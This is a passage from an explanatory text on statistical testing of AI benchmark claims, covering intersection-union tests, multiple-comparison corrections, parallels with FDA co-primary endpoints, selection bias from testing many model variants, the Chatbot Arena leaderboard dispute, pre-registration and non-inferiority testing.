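Strict dominance can be tested by running all five tests at 5% each, without correcting for the number of tests. Such corrections are used because each extra test usually adds another chance of a mistake. The best known, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which would leave 1% for each benchmark here. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proves in three steps that strict dominance doesn't need this correction.

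1. Suppose that strict dominance is false. Then there is some benchmark $j$ on which A is truly no better, so $\delta_j \le 0$.
2. A tester who claims dominance has seen A pass every test, including the one on benchmark $j$.
3. Passing every test cannot be more probable than passing that one, and the test on benchmark $j$ has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Therefore

$$P(\text{A passes every test}) \;\le\; P(\text{A passes test } j) \;\le\; 0.05.$$

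The argument does not assume independence, so it holds however strongly the errors on different benchmarks are correlated. It also holds whichever benchmark is $j$, and however many others are like it.

Berger also proved that, for one-sided tests of the usual kind, the bound is exact. The false-positive rate approaches 5% when A is tied with B on one benchmark and far ahead on all the others. A bare sweep also has its highest false-positive rate in this case. For five benchmarks with independent errors, where A is far ahead on every benchmark that is not a tie, the two rules compare as follows.

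| Benchmarks on which the models are tied | False positives if a sweep is enough | False positives with the intersection-union test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 5% |
| Two | 25% | 0.25% |
| All five | 3.1% | 0.00003% |

Berger was writing about industrial quality control, where a buyer must decide whether a product meets several standards at once. His example was upholstery fabric, for which the American Society for Testing and Materials listed nine requirements, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, a limit on shrinkage and several grades of colorfastness. Some of the measurements are averages, others are counts of samples that pass, and some are likely to be correlated. Berger thought a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to write. Under his theorem, the buyer doesn't need one, because each requirement can be tested separately with whatever test suits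 it.

The benchmarks in a suite can also require different tests. A tester can use McNemar's test on one, a permutation test on another and clustered standard errors on a third, then combine the results without any further statistical calculation.

The theorem assumes that each component test is valid. If the bootstrap test on a 40-item benchmark accepts 9% of false claims instead of 5%, the joint test's guaranteed limit on false claims also rises to 9%. A fault in the set-up, such as a time limit too tight for B, can be worse because it may help A pass several tests at once. The proof also assumes that the tester fixed the list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

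### Better everywhere and better somewhere

The *union-intersection test* differs from the intersection-union test in its null hypothesis, which is that A is no better than B on any benchmark. Rejecting it establishes only that A is better on at least one. A significant result on a single benchmark is enough to reject it, so the tests need a correction for the chance of a false positive, which grows with the number of benchmarks. Without one, if the models are equal and the errors are independent, at least one of five tests at the 5% level will favor A 23% of the time, and at least one of ten will do so 40% of the time.

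The example suite gives strong evidence that A is better than B on at least one benchmark. The p-value for mathematics is about 0.0001, and it stays below 0.001 after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by five. For the claim that A is better on every benchmark, the p-value is 0.34.

Testing whether a model beats one named rival on every benchmark requires no correction for the number of benchmarks, but software for comparing models often corrects by default. For instance, *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from IBM Research that picks a suitable test for each comparison of two systems and then adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons. That suits someone who will act on any significant difference. When the claim is that the model wins on every benchmark,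 the adjustment only reduces power. Suppose each of five independent tests has 80% power at the 5% level. At Bonferroni's 1% level, each has 56% power, and the probability of passing all five falls from 33% to 6%.

### What the joint claim costs

Even without a correction, the joint claim is hard to establish. If A is truly better on ten benchmarks, and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, the probability that all ten succeed is

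$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

when the errors are independent. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, A needs a chance of $0.8^{1/10}$, or 97.8%, on each.

The number of items this takes follows from the paired standard error. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, a benchmark with discordance rate $c$ and a true lead of $\delta$ needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + z)^2\,(c - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

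items, where $z$ is 0.84 for 80% power and 2.01 for 97.8%. The ratio of the two squared terms is $3.66^2/2.49^2$, so each of the ten benchmarks needs about 2.2 times as many items as it would on its own. The multiplier grows slowly after that. With twenty benchmarks it is 2.5.

Differences between the benchmarks in a suite often matter more than this multiplier. Suppose the true leads and discordance rates on the example suite equal those in the sample.

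| Benchmark | Items now | Items for 80% power on this benchmark alone | Items for 80% power on all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 370 | 680 |
| Science | 198 | 610 | 1,100 |
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 410 | 750 |
| Agent tasks | 100 | 1,570 | 2,860 |
| Knowledge | 2,000 | 11,100 | 20,200 |

The item counts in the last column would give every benchmark the same power, 95.6%. With its current items, the suite would establish strict dominance less than 2% of the time, even though we assume A is better on every benchmark. Almost four-fifths of the 25,600 items in the last column belong to the knowledge benchmark, where A's lead is half a point.

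Giving every benchmark equal power takes more items than necessary. Raising the other four benchmarks to 99% power each takes comparatively few extra items, and the knowledge benchmark then needs only 83% power. The total drops to about 19,800 items, of which the knowledge benchmark takes 12,300. When one lead is much smaller than the rest, most of the items needed for the joint claim go toward establishing that lead.

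In one real release table, Claude Fable 5.2's narrowest lead over GPT-6 Astra is 2.4 points, on Chartography. For that lead to pass its own test, the standard error of the difference would have to be below about 1.5 points. If exactly one of the two models answers correctly on a fifth of the questions, that takes more than 900 questions with one run each. The 35-point lead in robotics does not reduce this requirement.

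#### Correlated errors

Correlation can't raise the false-positive rate above 5%, but it does affect power. If each of ten tests had 80% power, the joint power would be 11% if their errors were independent and 80% if they were perfectly correlated, because A would then pass all ten or fail all ten. Real cases lie in between. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007) reports the joint power for drug trials with several outcome measures, each with 80% power. With nine measures, it was 25% at a correlation of 0.2, 40% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.8.

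The outcomes of a drug trial come from the same patients, and Offen and colleagues had seen correlations between such outcomes from 0.2 to 0.8. Two benchmarks normally share no items, so the sampling errors of A's lead in coding and A's lead in science are close to independent, and the joint power is close to the product of the separate powers. In this respect, superiority is harder to prove on every benchmark in a suite than on every outcome in a trial with the same number of outcomes.

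(A different correlation sometimes gets mixed up with this one. Models that are strong at coding tend to be strong at mathematics, so true leads tend to go together. That makes strict dominance more likely to be true, but it doesn't make a small benchmark any less noisy.)

### The same problem in drug trials

Drug regulators have required joint claims of this kind for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term *co-primary endpoints* for outcomes when a drug must show an effect on all of them to count as effective. The FDA's guidance to companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), includes the example of migraine. A company can measure whether patients are free of pain two hours after a dose and whether they are free of their most bothersome other symptom, and must then show an improvement on both. Trials of combination vaccines also normally have to show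 success against each pathogen that the vaccine targets.

The FDA tests each co-primary endpoint at the usual level, with no correction, because, as in Berger's proof, success requires passing every test. It contrasts this with trials in which passing on any one of several endpoints is enough. If such a trial had ten independent endpoints, each tested at the one-sided 2.5% level customary in medicine, a useless drug would appear to work 22% of the time.

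Combination drugs are an even closer parallel to a model with several rivals, because regulators have traditionally required the combination to beat each of its ingredients. Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, studied how to test whether one treatment, named in advance, is better than each of $K$ others. Their *min test* uses only the smallest of the $K$ test statistics, so it is the intersection-union test again. A developer could use it to test a claim that a model beats three rivals on ten benchmarks. That claim has thirty components, and each still needs to be tested only at the 5% level. The model must be named in advance, because the proof doesn't cover one chosen because it had the best results.

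The loss of power is a serious concern for drug companies. Offen and colleagues, writing for an expert team of the American drug industry's trade association, found that trials in many diseases had to succeed on every one of several endpoints. Alzheimer's disease and asthma had two co-primary endpoints, glaucoma had nine (eye pressure at three times of day on three visits), and vaccines often had ten or more. They calculated that nine independent endpoints require 1.96 times as many patients as one. The FDA acknowledges this loss of power. It suggests about 90% power on each of two endpoints, so that the joint power is at least 80%, and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two.

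Offen and colleagues first recommended having fewer endpoints, and they proposed a useful test for choosing them. If a drug had a p-value of 0.01 on one endpoint and 0.06 on another, and swapping the two values would change the verdict on the drug, then the endpoints are not equally important and should not both be co-primary. Migraine trials at the time had four co-primary endpoints, which were relief from pain, nausea, sensitivity to light and sensitivity to sound. Patients ranked pain relief above the other three, and the approach in the FDA's 2022 guidance has two co-primary endpoints.

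It is worth checking whether all the benchmarks in a suite matter equally. Few buyers of a coding model would take a narrow loss in chart reading as seriously as a narrow loss in coding. A developer can honestly claim superiority on a few important benchmarks if it names them beforehand. This is a smaller claim, since "on every benchmark" then means every benchmark on a short list.

### Is the test too strict?

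Many statisticians have found the intersection-union test needlessly conservative. When models A and B are exactly equal on two benchmarks, the test falsely declares A better on both only one time in 400, well below the conventional limit of one in 20. It is nearly as unlikely to declare A better when A really is slightly better on both. Much of the theoretical work on the test since the 1980s has been an attempt to make it less conservative by using more of the permitted error rate.

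#### More powerful tests

In a 1988 paper, Berger described a test that supports a claim of dominance in more cases than the intersection-union test does. He measures each of A's leads in standard errors and divides the range from zero upwards into ten bands, with boundaries at 0, 0.13, 0.25, 0.39, 0.52, 0.67, 0.84, 1.04, 1.28 and 1.64. If A is truly level with B on a benchmark, its result there has a 5% chance of landing in any given band. The intersection-union test supports a claim of dominance when every result is in the top band, above 1.64. Berger's test supports the claim whenever all the results are in the same band, whichever band that is.

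The false-positive rate stays at 5%. If two benchmarks have independent errors and the models are truly equal on the first, the first result has only a 5% chance of falling in the same band as the second, whichever band that is. Berger showed that the risk is no greater if A is truly worse on the first benchmark. Any results that establish dominance under the old test also do so under the new one, as do some others, so the new test has more power whatever the true differences are. When the models are nearly equal on both benchmarks, power rises tenfold, from 0.25% to 2.5%.

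Liu and Berger (1993) later constructed such tests for errors with any known pattern of correlation, in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*. In their comparison for two hypotheses tested at the 10% level, the new test raises the probability of success from 6% to 11% when both true leads are half a standard error. At two standard errors the probability rises from 63% to 64%, and at three there is no visible gain. The new test therefore adds almost nothing when there is enough data for a decent chance of success.

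Berger's test also gains power near equality in a way that is hard to accept. Suppose A leads by 0.05 standard errors on one benchmark and 0.10 on the other, so the scores are practically the same. Both results lie in the lowest band, so the test declares A superior on both. If A had led by a full standard error on the second benchmark, the results would lie in different bands and the claim would fail. On the example suite the leads are 2.9, 1.4, 3.9, 0.6 and 1.1 standard errors, so the test doesn't help A there either.

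In *The Emperor's New Tests* (1999), Michael Perlman and Lang Wu criticized this whole approach, arguing that a test is defective, however good its error rates, if it treats results close to the null hypothesis as significant evidence against it. Berger's second, still more powerful test can even conclude that every true mean is positive when every sample mean is negative. Berger himself had called that test counterintuitive and thought it might be mainly of theoretical interest.

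Perlman and Wu also pointed out that the new tests reject the null hypothesis more often whether it is false or true, so they make more false claims, up to the 5% limit. They are better only for someone who regards every false-positive rate below 5% as equally good. This disagreement reflects an older one between Ronald Fisher, who saw a test as a way to weigh the evidence in the data at hand, and Jerzy Neyman, who judged a test by its error rates over many uses. For the related problem of showing that two drugs have nearly the same effect, Perlman and Wu advised anyone unhappy with the standard test to collect more observations.

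A sensible test of benchmark claims should be *monotone*, meaning that a model never loses a claim by scoring higher. Otherwise, a developer could gain the right to call its model superior by making it worse on some benchmark. Erich Lehmann proved in 1952 that, under conditions that include independent normal errors, the intersection-union test is the most powerful monotone test. Any test that is more powerful everywhere therefore cannot be monotone, and Berger's test is an example.

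#### Looser thresholds

A monotone alternative keeps the form of the test but relaxes the 5% level. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) suggested this to the FDA in their *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*. They pointed out that with two independent tests at the 2.5% level, the chance of passing both by mistake is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%. Testing each at 15.8%, the square root of 2.5%, would raise the joint rate to 2.5% and give far more power. They added that the right adjustment depends on how closely the tests are related.

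The false approval rate also depends on the drug's true effects, and the calculation assumes it has none on either endpoint. A drug that works very well on one endpoint and not at all on the other would win approval 15.8% of the time. The threshold for each endpoint also loosens as more are added. For five benchmarks and a joint rate of 5%, it would be $0.05^{1/5}$, or about 0.55. A p-value above 0.5 means that A scored lower than B, so A could score slightly lower on all five benchmarks and still be declared better on every one.

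Offen and colleagues favored a milder version. They accepted that a drug might fail on only one endpoint, but thought it unrealistic to plan for one that also has an enormous effect on all the others. Their first idea was to control the error rate only over effects of plausible size. This gained very little in trials with more than 50 patients per group, because even a moderate effect is then almost sure to be significant, so the worst case they considered unrealistic can still occur.

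Their second idea, which they developed with Chuang-Stein in a companion paper, was to control an average. For two endpoints, the average is over three cases: no effect on the first and a huge one on the second, the reverse, and no effect on either. If $\alpha$ is the level of each test and the endpoints are independent, the error rates in the three cases are $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$. Setting the average equal to 2.5% gives

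$$\frac{2\alpha + \alpha^2}{3} = 0.025, \qquad \alpha \approx 3.7\%.$$

The permitted level rises with the number of endpoints. Offen and colleagues put it at 8.2% for four independent endpoints and 12.1% for nine. For nine endpoints with a correlation of 0.8, it is 5.2%.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA refused to allow a higher significance level for each co-primary endpoint, even 6 or 7% instead of 5%, reasoning that this would weaken the evidence for effects that are all essential. Offen and colleagues had already responded to a similar objection, that a drug might be approved without reaching the usual level on any endpoint. They argued that consistently strong results on several endpoints are good evidence when taken together.

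That argument is fair when the question is whether a drug works in general, but much weaker when the claim covers every endpoint. It is weaker still for AI models, because the case that seemed unrealistic in medicine is common in release tables. A test of strict dominance has to work for pairs like GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, where the lead is above 90 points on one benchmark and below half a point on another.

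Looser thresholds would also invite abuse. At a workshop in 2004, participants worried that companies would add endpoints to qualify for a higher significance level. Offen and colleagues suggested allowing no adjustment for endpoints that the regulator had not asked for. Benchmarks have no such regulator, so a developer could add a few on which its model was sure to win, and each would make the test easier to pass on the one benchmark in doubt.

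#### A Bayesian comparison

Offen and colleagues also described a Bayesian rule, which accepts the joint claim if the probability that every difference is positive is high enough. Suppose that, before the test, all sizes of lead were equally likely on each benchmark in the example suite, independently of the others. The probability that A is truly better is then above 99% for coding and mathematics, 92% for science, 85% for knowledge and 73% for agent tasks. Multiplying these gives a 58% chance that A is better on all five, which is too low to report strict dominance as a finding.

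The intersection-union test can even look lenient by this measure. If A had a p-value of 0.05 on each of ten independent tests, the intersection-union test would establish strict dominance, but the Bayesian calculation would give it a probability of only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Part of the gap comes from the starting assumption, which gave A only one chance in 1,024 of being better on all ten. Strong models tend to be strong on most benchmarks, so a more realistic assumption would usually raise the 60%, perhaps by a lot. It would also be very unusual for all ten results to fall exactly at the threshold. Still, a 5% false-positive rate does not make a claim of strict dominance 95% likely to be true, and a claim whose largest p-value is 0.001 deserves more trust than one whose largest is 0.05.

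## When many comparisons need a correction

Whether a developer must correct for the number of tests depends on what it wants to claim. Model A fails the test of strict dominance on the example suite, so a developer with those results would have to make a weaker claim, such as that A is better at coding and mathematics, or on at least two of the five benchmarks. Either of these claims needs a correction. The claim that A is better on all five doesn't, because A must pass every test to support it.

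| Claim | Method | Result on the example suite |
|---|---|---|
| Better on all five | Test each at 5%, no correction | Not established |
| Better on at least one | Bonferroni | Established |
| Better on these particular ones | Holm | Established for coding and mathematics |
| Better on at least this many | Partial conjunction test | Established for two |

A tester who names a single benchmark before seeing any results, and makes a claim about that one alone, needs no correction either.

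### Naming the winning benchmarks

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of tests. It was 23% in the earlier example of five uncorrected tests. Bonferroni's correction tests each of the five benchmarks at the 1% level, which keeps the rate to at most 5%. This holds however the errors are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

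Sture Holm published a less demanding procedure with the same guarantee in 1979.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and claim superiority on every benchmark before it.

In the example suite, the p-value for mathematics (about 0.0001) is below its Holm threshold of 0.01, and the p-value for coding (0.003) is below its threshold of 0.0125. The p-value for science (0.12) is above its threshold of 0.0167, so the procedure stops there. The same two benchmarks would be significant under Bonferroni. If the p-value for coding had been 0.012, it would have been significant only under Holm.

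The thresholds can safely rise because each correct claim leaves fewer chances for a false one. Suppose A is truly no better on three of the five benchmarks. At most two correct claims can come before the first false one, so that false claim's p-value must be at most 0.05/3. The probability that at least one of the three benchmarks' p-values is that low is at most 5%.

Holm's procedure and the intersection-union test can give results that look contradictory. If all five p-values were 0.04, the intersection-union test would establish that A is better on every benchmark, but Holm's procedure wouldn't establish that A is better on any particular one. Either is valid if the tester commits to it beforehand, but running both and reporting whichever succeeds is not valid. Hochberg's procedure avoids the conflict. It uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value, so if that value is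 at most 0.05, it establishes that A is better on all five benchmarks. Unlike Holm's procedure, it requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

Researchers with hundreds of tests often accept a few errors and instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of claims made that are false, with the share counted as zero when no claims are made. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of $N$ p-values is at most $0.05\,i/N$, and accepts the claims with the $i$ smallest p-values. The original proof covered independent tests, and *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence. On the example suite the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and coding and mathematics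 again survive.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a poor fit for release tables, because a developer can loosen the test by adding easy wins. Suppose two models are tied on five benchmarks, and the developer of A adds 15 others on which A is certain to win. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold for the smallest p-value among the ties rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If errors are independent, the table will then contain at least one false win more than 18% of the time. The false discovery rate stays within 5% because the 15 true wins keep the average share of false wins low. The added wins don't loosen Holm's procedure, whose threshold for that p-value stays at 0.05/5, or 0.01.

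### Counting wins without naming them

A developer may care about how many benchmarks its model wins and not about which ones. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapted a method for this from work by Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller in 2008. A *partial conjunction test* has the null hypothesis that A is truly better on fewer than $u$ of $N$ benchmarks. If $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest p-value, the p-value for the claim "at least $u$" is

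$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

When $u = 2$ and $N = 5$, the null hypothesis implies that A is no better on at least four benchmarks. Only one benchmark lies outside any given set of four such benchmarks, so if the two smallest p-values are both below some threshold $t$, at least one of the four has a p-value below $t$. The probability of that is at most $4t$, which is where the factor of four comes from.

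A second version uses Fisher's method of combining p-values. It sets aside the $u - 1$ smallest p-values and compares $-2\sum_{i=u}^{N} \ln p_{(i)}$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2(N-u+1)$ degrees of freedom. In effect, it tests whether the remaining p-values are too small as a group to be due to chance. This version is often more powerful, but it assumes the tests are independent.

| Claim about the example suite | p-value (Bonferroni version) | p-value (Fisher version) |
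|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| At least two | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| At least three | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| At least four | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| All five | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The tester reads down the table and stops at the first failure, so both versions support the claim "at least two of five". The last row is the intersection-union test again, and the first row of the Bonferroni version is the ordinary Bonferroni correction.

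Dror and colleagues wanted to replace the practice of counting the datasets with a p-value below 0.05. In one comparison of two methods for classifying product reviews as positive or negative, 10 of 12 pairs of product categories had p-values below 0.05. The 12 comparisons used only four test sets, so the Bonferroni version was needed, and it gave a valid count of six. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and two equally good algorithms, the Fisher version gave at least one false win 23% of the time, compared with just under 5% for the Bonferroni version.

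The corrected count can also be higher than the naive count of p-values below 0.05. A grammatical parser called Mate scored higher than another parser, Redshift, on all seven kinds of English text, but only two of the p-values were below 0.05. The other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Seven p-values this small are unlikely to occur together by chance, and the Fisher version estimated at least five true wins. Holm's procedure could identify only one of them.

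In a comparison of two part-of-speech taggers on 23 languages, they list six on which MIMICK "outperforms" its rival, but their own table shows MIMICK behind on three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values evidently tested for a difference in either direction. A count of wins needs one-sided p-values, because two-sided ones also pick up significant losses.

### Ranking several models

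The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and ranking six models involves 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in paired tests without a correction.

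| Higher score | Lower score | Gap (points) | p-value | Significant after Holm | Significant in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | No | No |
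| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | No | No |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections find the same three pairs significant. The last column uses a Bonferroni correction with a *mixed model*, which estimates the effects of AI models, subjects and questions together. Its p-value for the third pair was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would find all five pairs significant, but comparisons that share models may not meet its conditions.

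No model was significantly better than the one ranked just below it, even without a correction. Mistral-7B-v0.1 came first, but the data do not show that it is better than the models in second and third place. The data support only a few claims, all about models far apart in the ranking.

The 14 subjects barely affect these p-values, because the mixed model gives each subject one level of difficulty for all six AI models, and that cancels when one AI model's score is subtracted from another's. The mixed model does not allow for one AI model being relatively strong in law and another in physics, so the results apply to this particular mix of subjects.

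Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. A *repeated-measures analysis of variance*, a single test of whether any of the models differ, had a false-positive rate of 5%. On the six real models, that test was significant (p = 0.0005), but it does not identify which models differ.

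### The best of many variants

Chandrahas argues that a correction should cover every comparison a tester made, including those left out of the report. Readers of a release table can't apply that rule, because they don't know how many checkpoints, prompts and effort settings the developer tried. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.)

The resulting bias is easy to calculate when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests $k$ variants on the same $n$ items, and any two of them have a discordance rate of $c$. The difference between two variants then has a variance of $c/n$, so each variant contributes noise of its own with a variance of $c/2n$. The highest of the $k$ scores exceeds the true score by an average of

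$$\text{bias} = \kappa_k \sqrt{\frac{c}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On a benchmark with 500 items and a discordance rate of 16%, the bias is as follows.

| Variants tested | $\kappa_k$ | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 |

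Most of the increase in false positives comes from the first few variants. If a rival model is as good as all ten variants and disagrees with each of them equally often, the best of the ten will still appear significantly better than the rival in a paired test about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

Real variants differ in quality, so the bias is smaller because the winner's high score partly reflects better quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the bias in this case by multiplying $\kappa_k$ by the spread of the measured scores and by the share of their variance that is noise.

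The bias also depends on what the developer selects for. If it picks the variant with the highest average over five equally noisy benchmarks, each score is overstated by less than half as much (0.9 points for ten variants). If it picks a different variant for each benchmark, every row has the full bias, and the table doesn't describe any one model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team did this in 2025 and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

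Choosing a prompt has the same effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The best prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above a reference value that weights every shortlisted prompt nearly equally, so some of the gap is a real advantage of the best prompt. They also repeatedly chose the best prompt on half the questions and tested it on the other half, where it scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower. This drop is a better estimate of the bias.

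Selection can inflate the top score on a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries from the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a subset of the benchmark's 500 tasks, ranked the entries again, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

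Xu and colleagues found larger biases on smaller benchmarks, up to 3.9 points on one with 50 tasks. In a check on 14 benchmarks, they picked the winner on half the tasks and scored it on the rest. Their correction reduced the average error from 2.4 to 0.7 points. The correction does not account for variants that a developer tested but never submitted.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unpublished variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified models that companies were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could test many variants and publish only one score. Several of the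 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

To measure how much submitting several variants can raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less useful because the text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

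In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators replied that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. They said the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By their analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new users vote on the released model. They also noted the two identical copies had overlapping error bars.

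The error bars do overlap, and a gap of 17 points between identical models is unremarkable when each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But choosing the highest-scoring variant favors those that scored well by chance. With error bars that wide, the best of 27 equal variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The operators' point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the choice are not biased by it. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This remedy isn't available for a fixed benchmark, because its items stay the same after the release.

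The operators had earlier defended the policy by saying they publish only the score of the model the company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still choose its highest-scoring model for release and leave the others unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing the scores of all variants and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

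### Dropped benchmarks and registration

Developers also choose which benchmarks and rivals to show, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns. It is hard to establish how often they do this to make a model look better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that developers were thought to optimize for and from other benchmarks, then compared the two sets of estimates. It found no statistically significant evidence of optimization or strategic reporting. That counts against a large general effect, but comparing known scores can't detect a benchmark that a developer ran and never mentioned.

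The intersection-union test gives no protection against a developer who drops every benchmark on which its model failed, because the model will always pass on the rest. Suppose A is far ahead on five of ten benchmarks and tied on the other five, and its developer keeps only the significant wins. If the errors are independent, at least one tie will be kept as a false win 23% of the time. This is the familywise error rate for five tests, which applies because dropping the failures turns a claim about all the benchmarks into a claim about particular ones. If the developer discloses all ten results, a reader can apply Holm's procedure to them.

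Choosing among variants defeats the test in another way. Its guarantee holds only if a model that is no better on some benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and the best of ten equal variants has a chance of 25%. Again, disclosure makes a correction possible. If a developer chose its model from ten variants, requiring a p-value of 0.005 or less on every benchmark keeps the risk of a false claim to 5%. (Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the worse mistake is to underestimate a model.)

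Drug companies have to prevent such selection in advance. The FDA asks them to specify every endpoint, time point, patient group and analysis before the trial, and it accepts later changes only if they come before the data analysis and include a suitable correction. For a claim about benchmarks, a public registration would specify in advance the rival model, the exact version of the developer's own model, the benchmarks, the prompts, tools and effort settings, the number of runs and the statistical test. Nobody could then drop a benchmark unnoticed or replace the model with a variant that happened to score higher.

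Registration has to come before the selection, which is difficult when developers track public benchmarks throughout training. By release, a developer may have chosen the model partly for its scores on the suite's items. Rerunning those items removes the luck of particular runs, but the chosen variant may still, by chance, suit them better than it suits other similar items. The test therefore needs items that weren't used to choose the model.

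A looser form of registration has some support in AI safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) urges developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, while leaving them free to revise their interpretation later. That freedom makes sense for a warning sign because new information may change what a result means. But if a developer is claiming that its model is better, the same freedom would let it choose a new criterion after seeing the scores.

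## Non-inferiority and equivalence, and how to set the margin

Developers of a cheaper or faster model often need it only to be about as good as an existing one. Finding no significant difference between the two doesn't establish this, though it is commonly reported as showing that they perform the same. A test can miss a real difference because it has too few items, as the 100 agent tasks in the example suite usually would if the true lead were three points. If two models get different results on only five tasks, no outcome can be significant at the 0.05 level, because the two-sided p-value is 0.06 even when one model wins all five. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of equal performance therefore gives developers a reason to test as little as possible.

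Conversely, a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. The 8-bit Llama model that Kübler and colleagues tested was almost certainly less accurate than the original, but the 90% interval for the drop in accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Many users would accept that for a cheaper model. A tester needs a margin to decide whether a difference is small enough to ignore.

### Two claims and their tests

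Let $\delta$ be the new model's true score minus the comparator's, and $m$ the margin. The new model is *non-inferior* if it is worse by less than the margin, and the two models are *equivalent* if they differ by less than the margin in either direction:

$$\text{non-inferiority: } \delta > -m \qquad\qquad \text{equivalence: } -m < \delta < m$$

A non-inferior model can be anything from slightly worse than the baseline to far better. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by a margin of $m$ or more, and the tester rejects it if the lower confidence bound on the difference (new minus baseline) is above $-m$. When $m = 0$, this is the ordinary test of superiority.

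The standard equivalence test is *TOST* (two one-sided tests). Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, argued for it in a 1987 paper on comparing versions of the same drug. The test uses a reported difference $d$ and its standard error SE as follows.

1. Reject "worse by $m$ or more" if $(d + m)/\mathrm{SE}$ is at least 1.645.
2. Reject "better by $m$ or more" if $(m - d)/\mathrm{SE}$ is at least 1.645.
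3. Claim equivalence only if both hypotheses fall.

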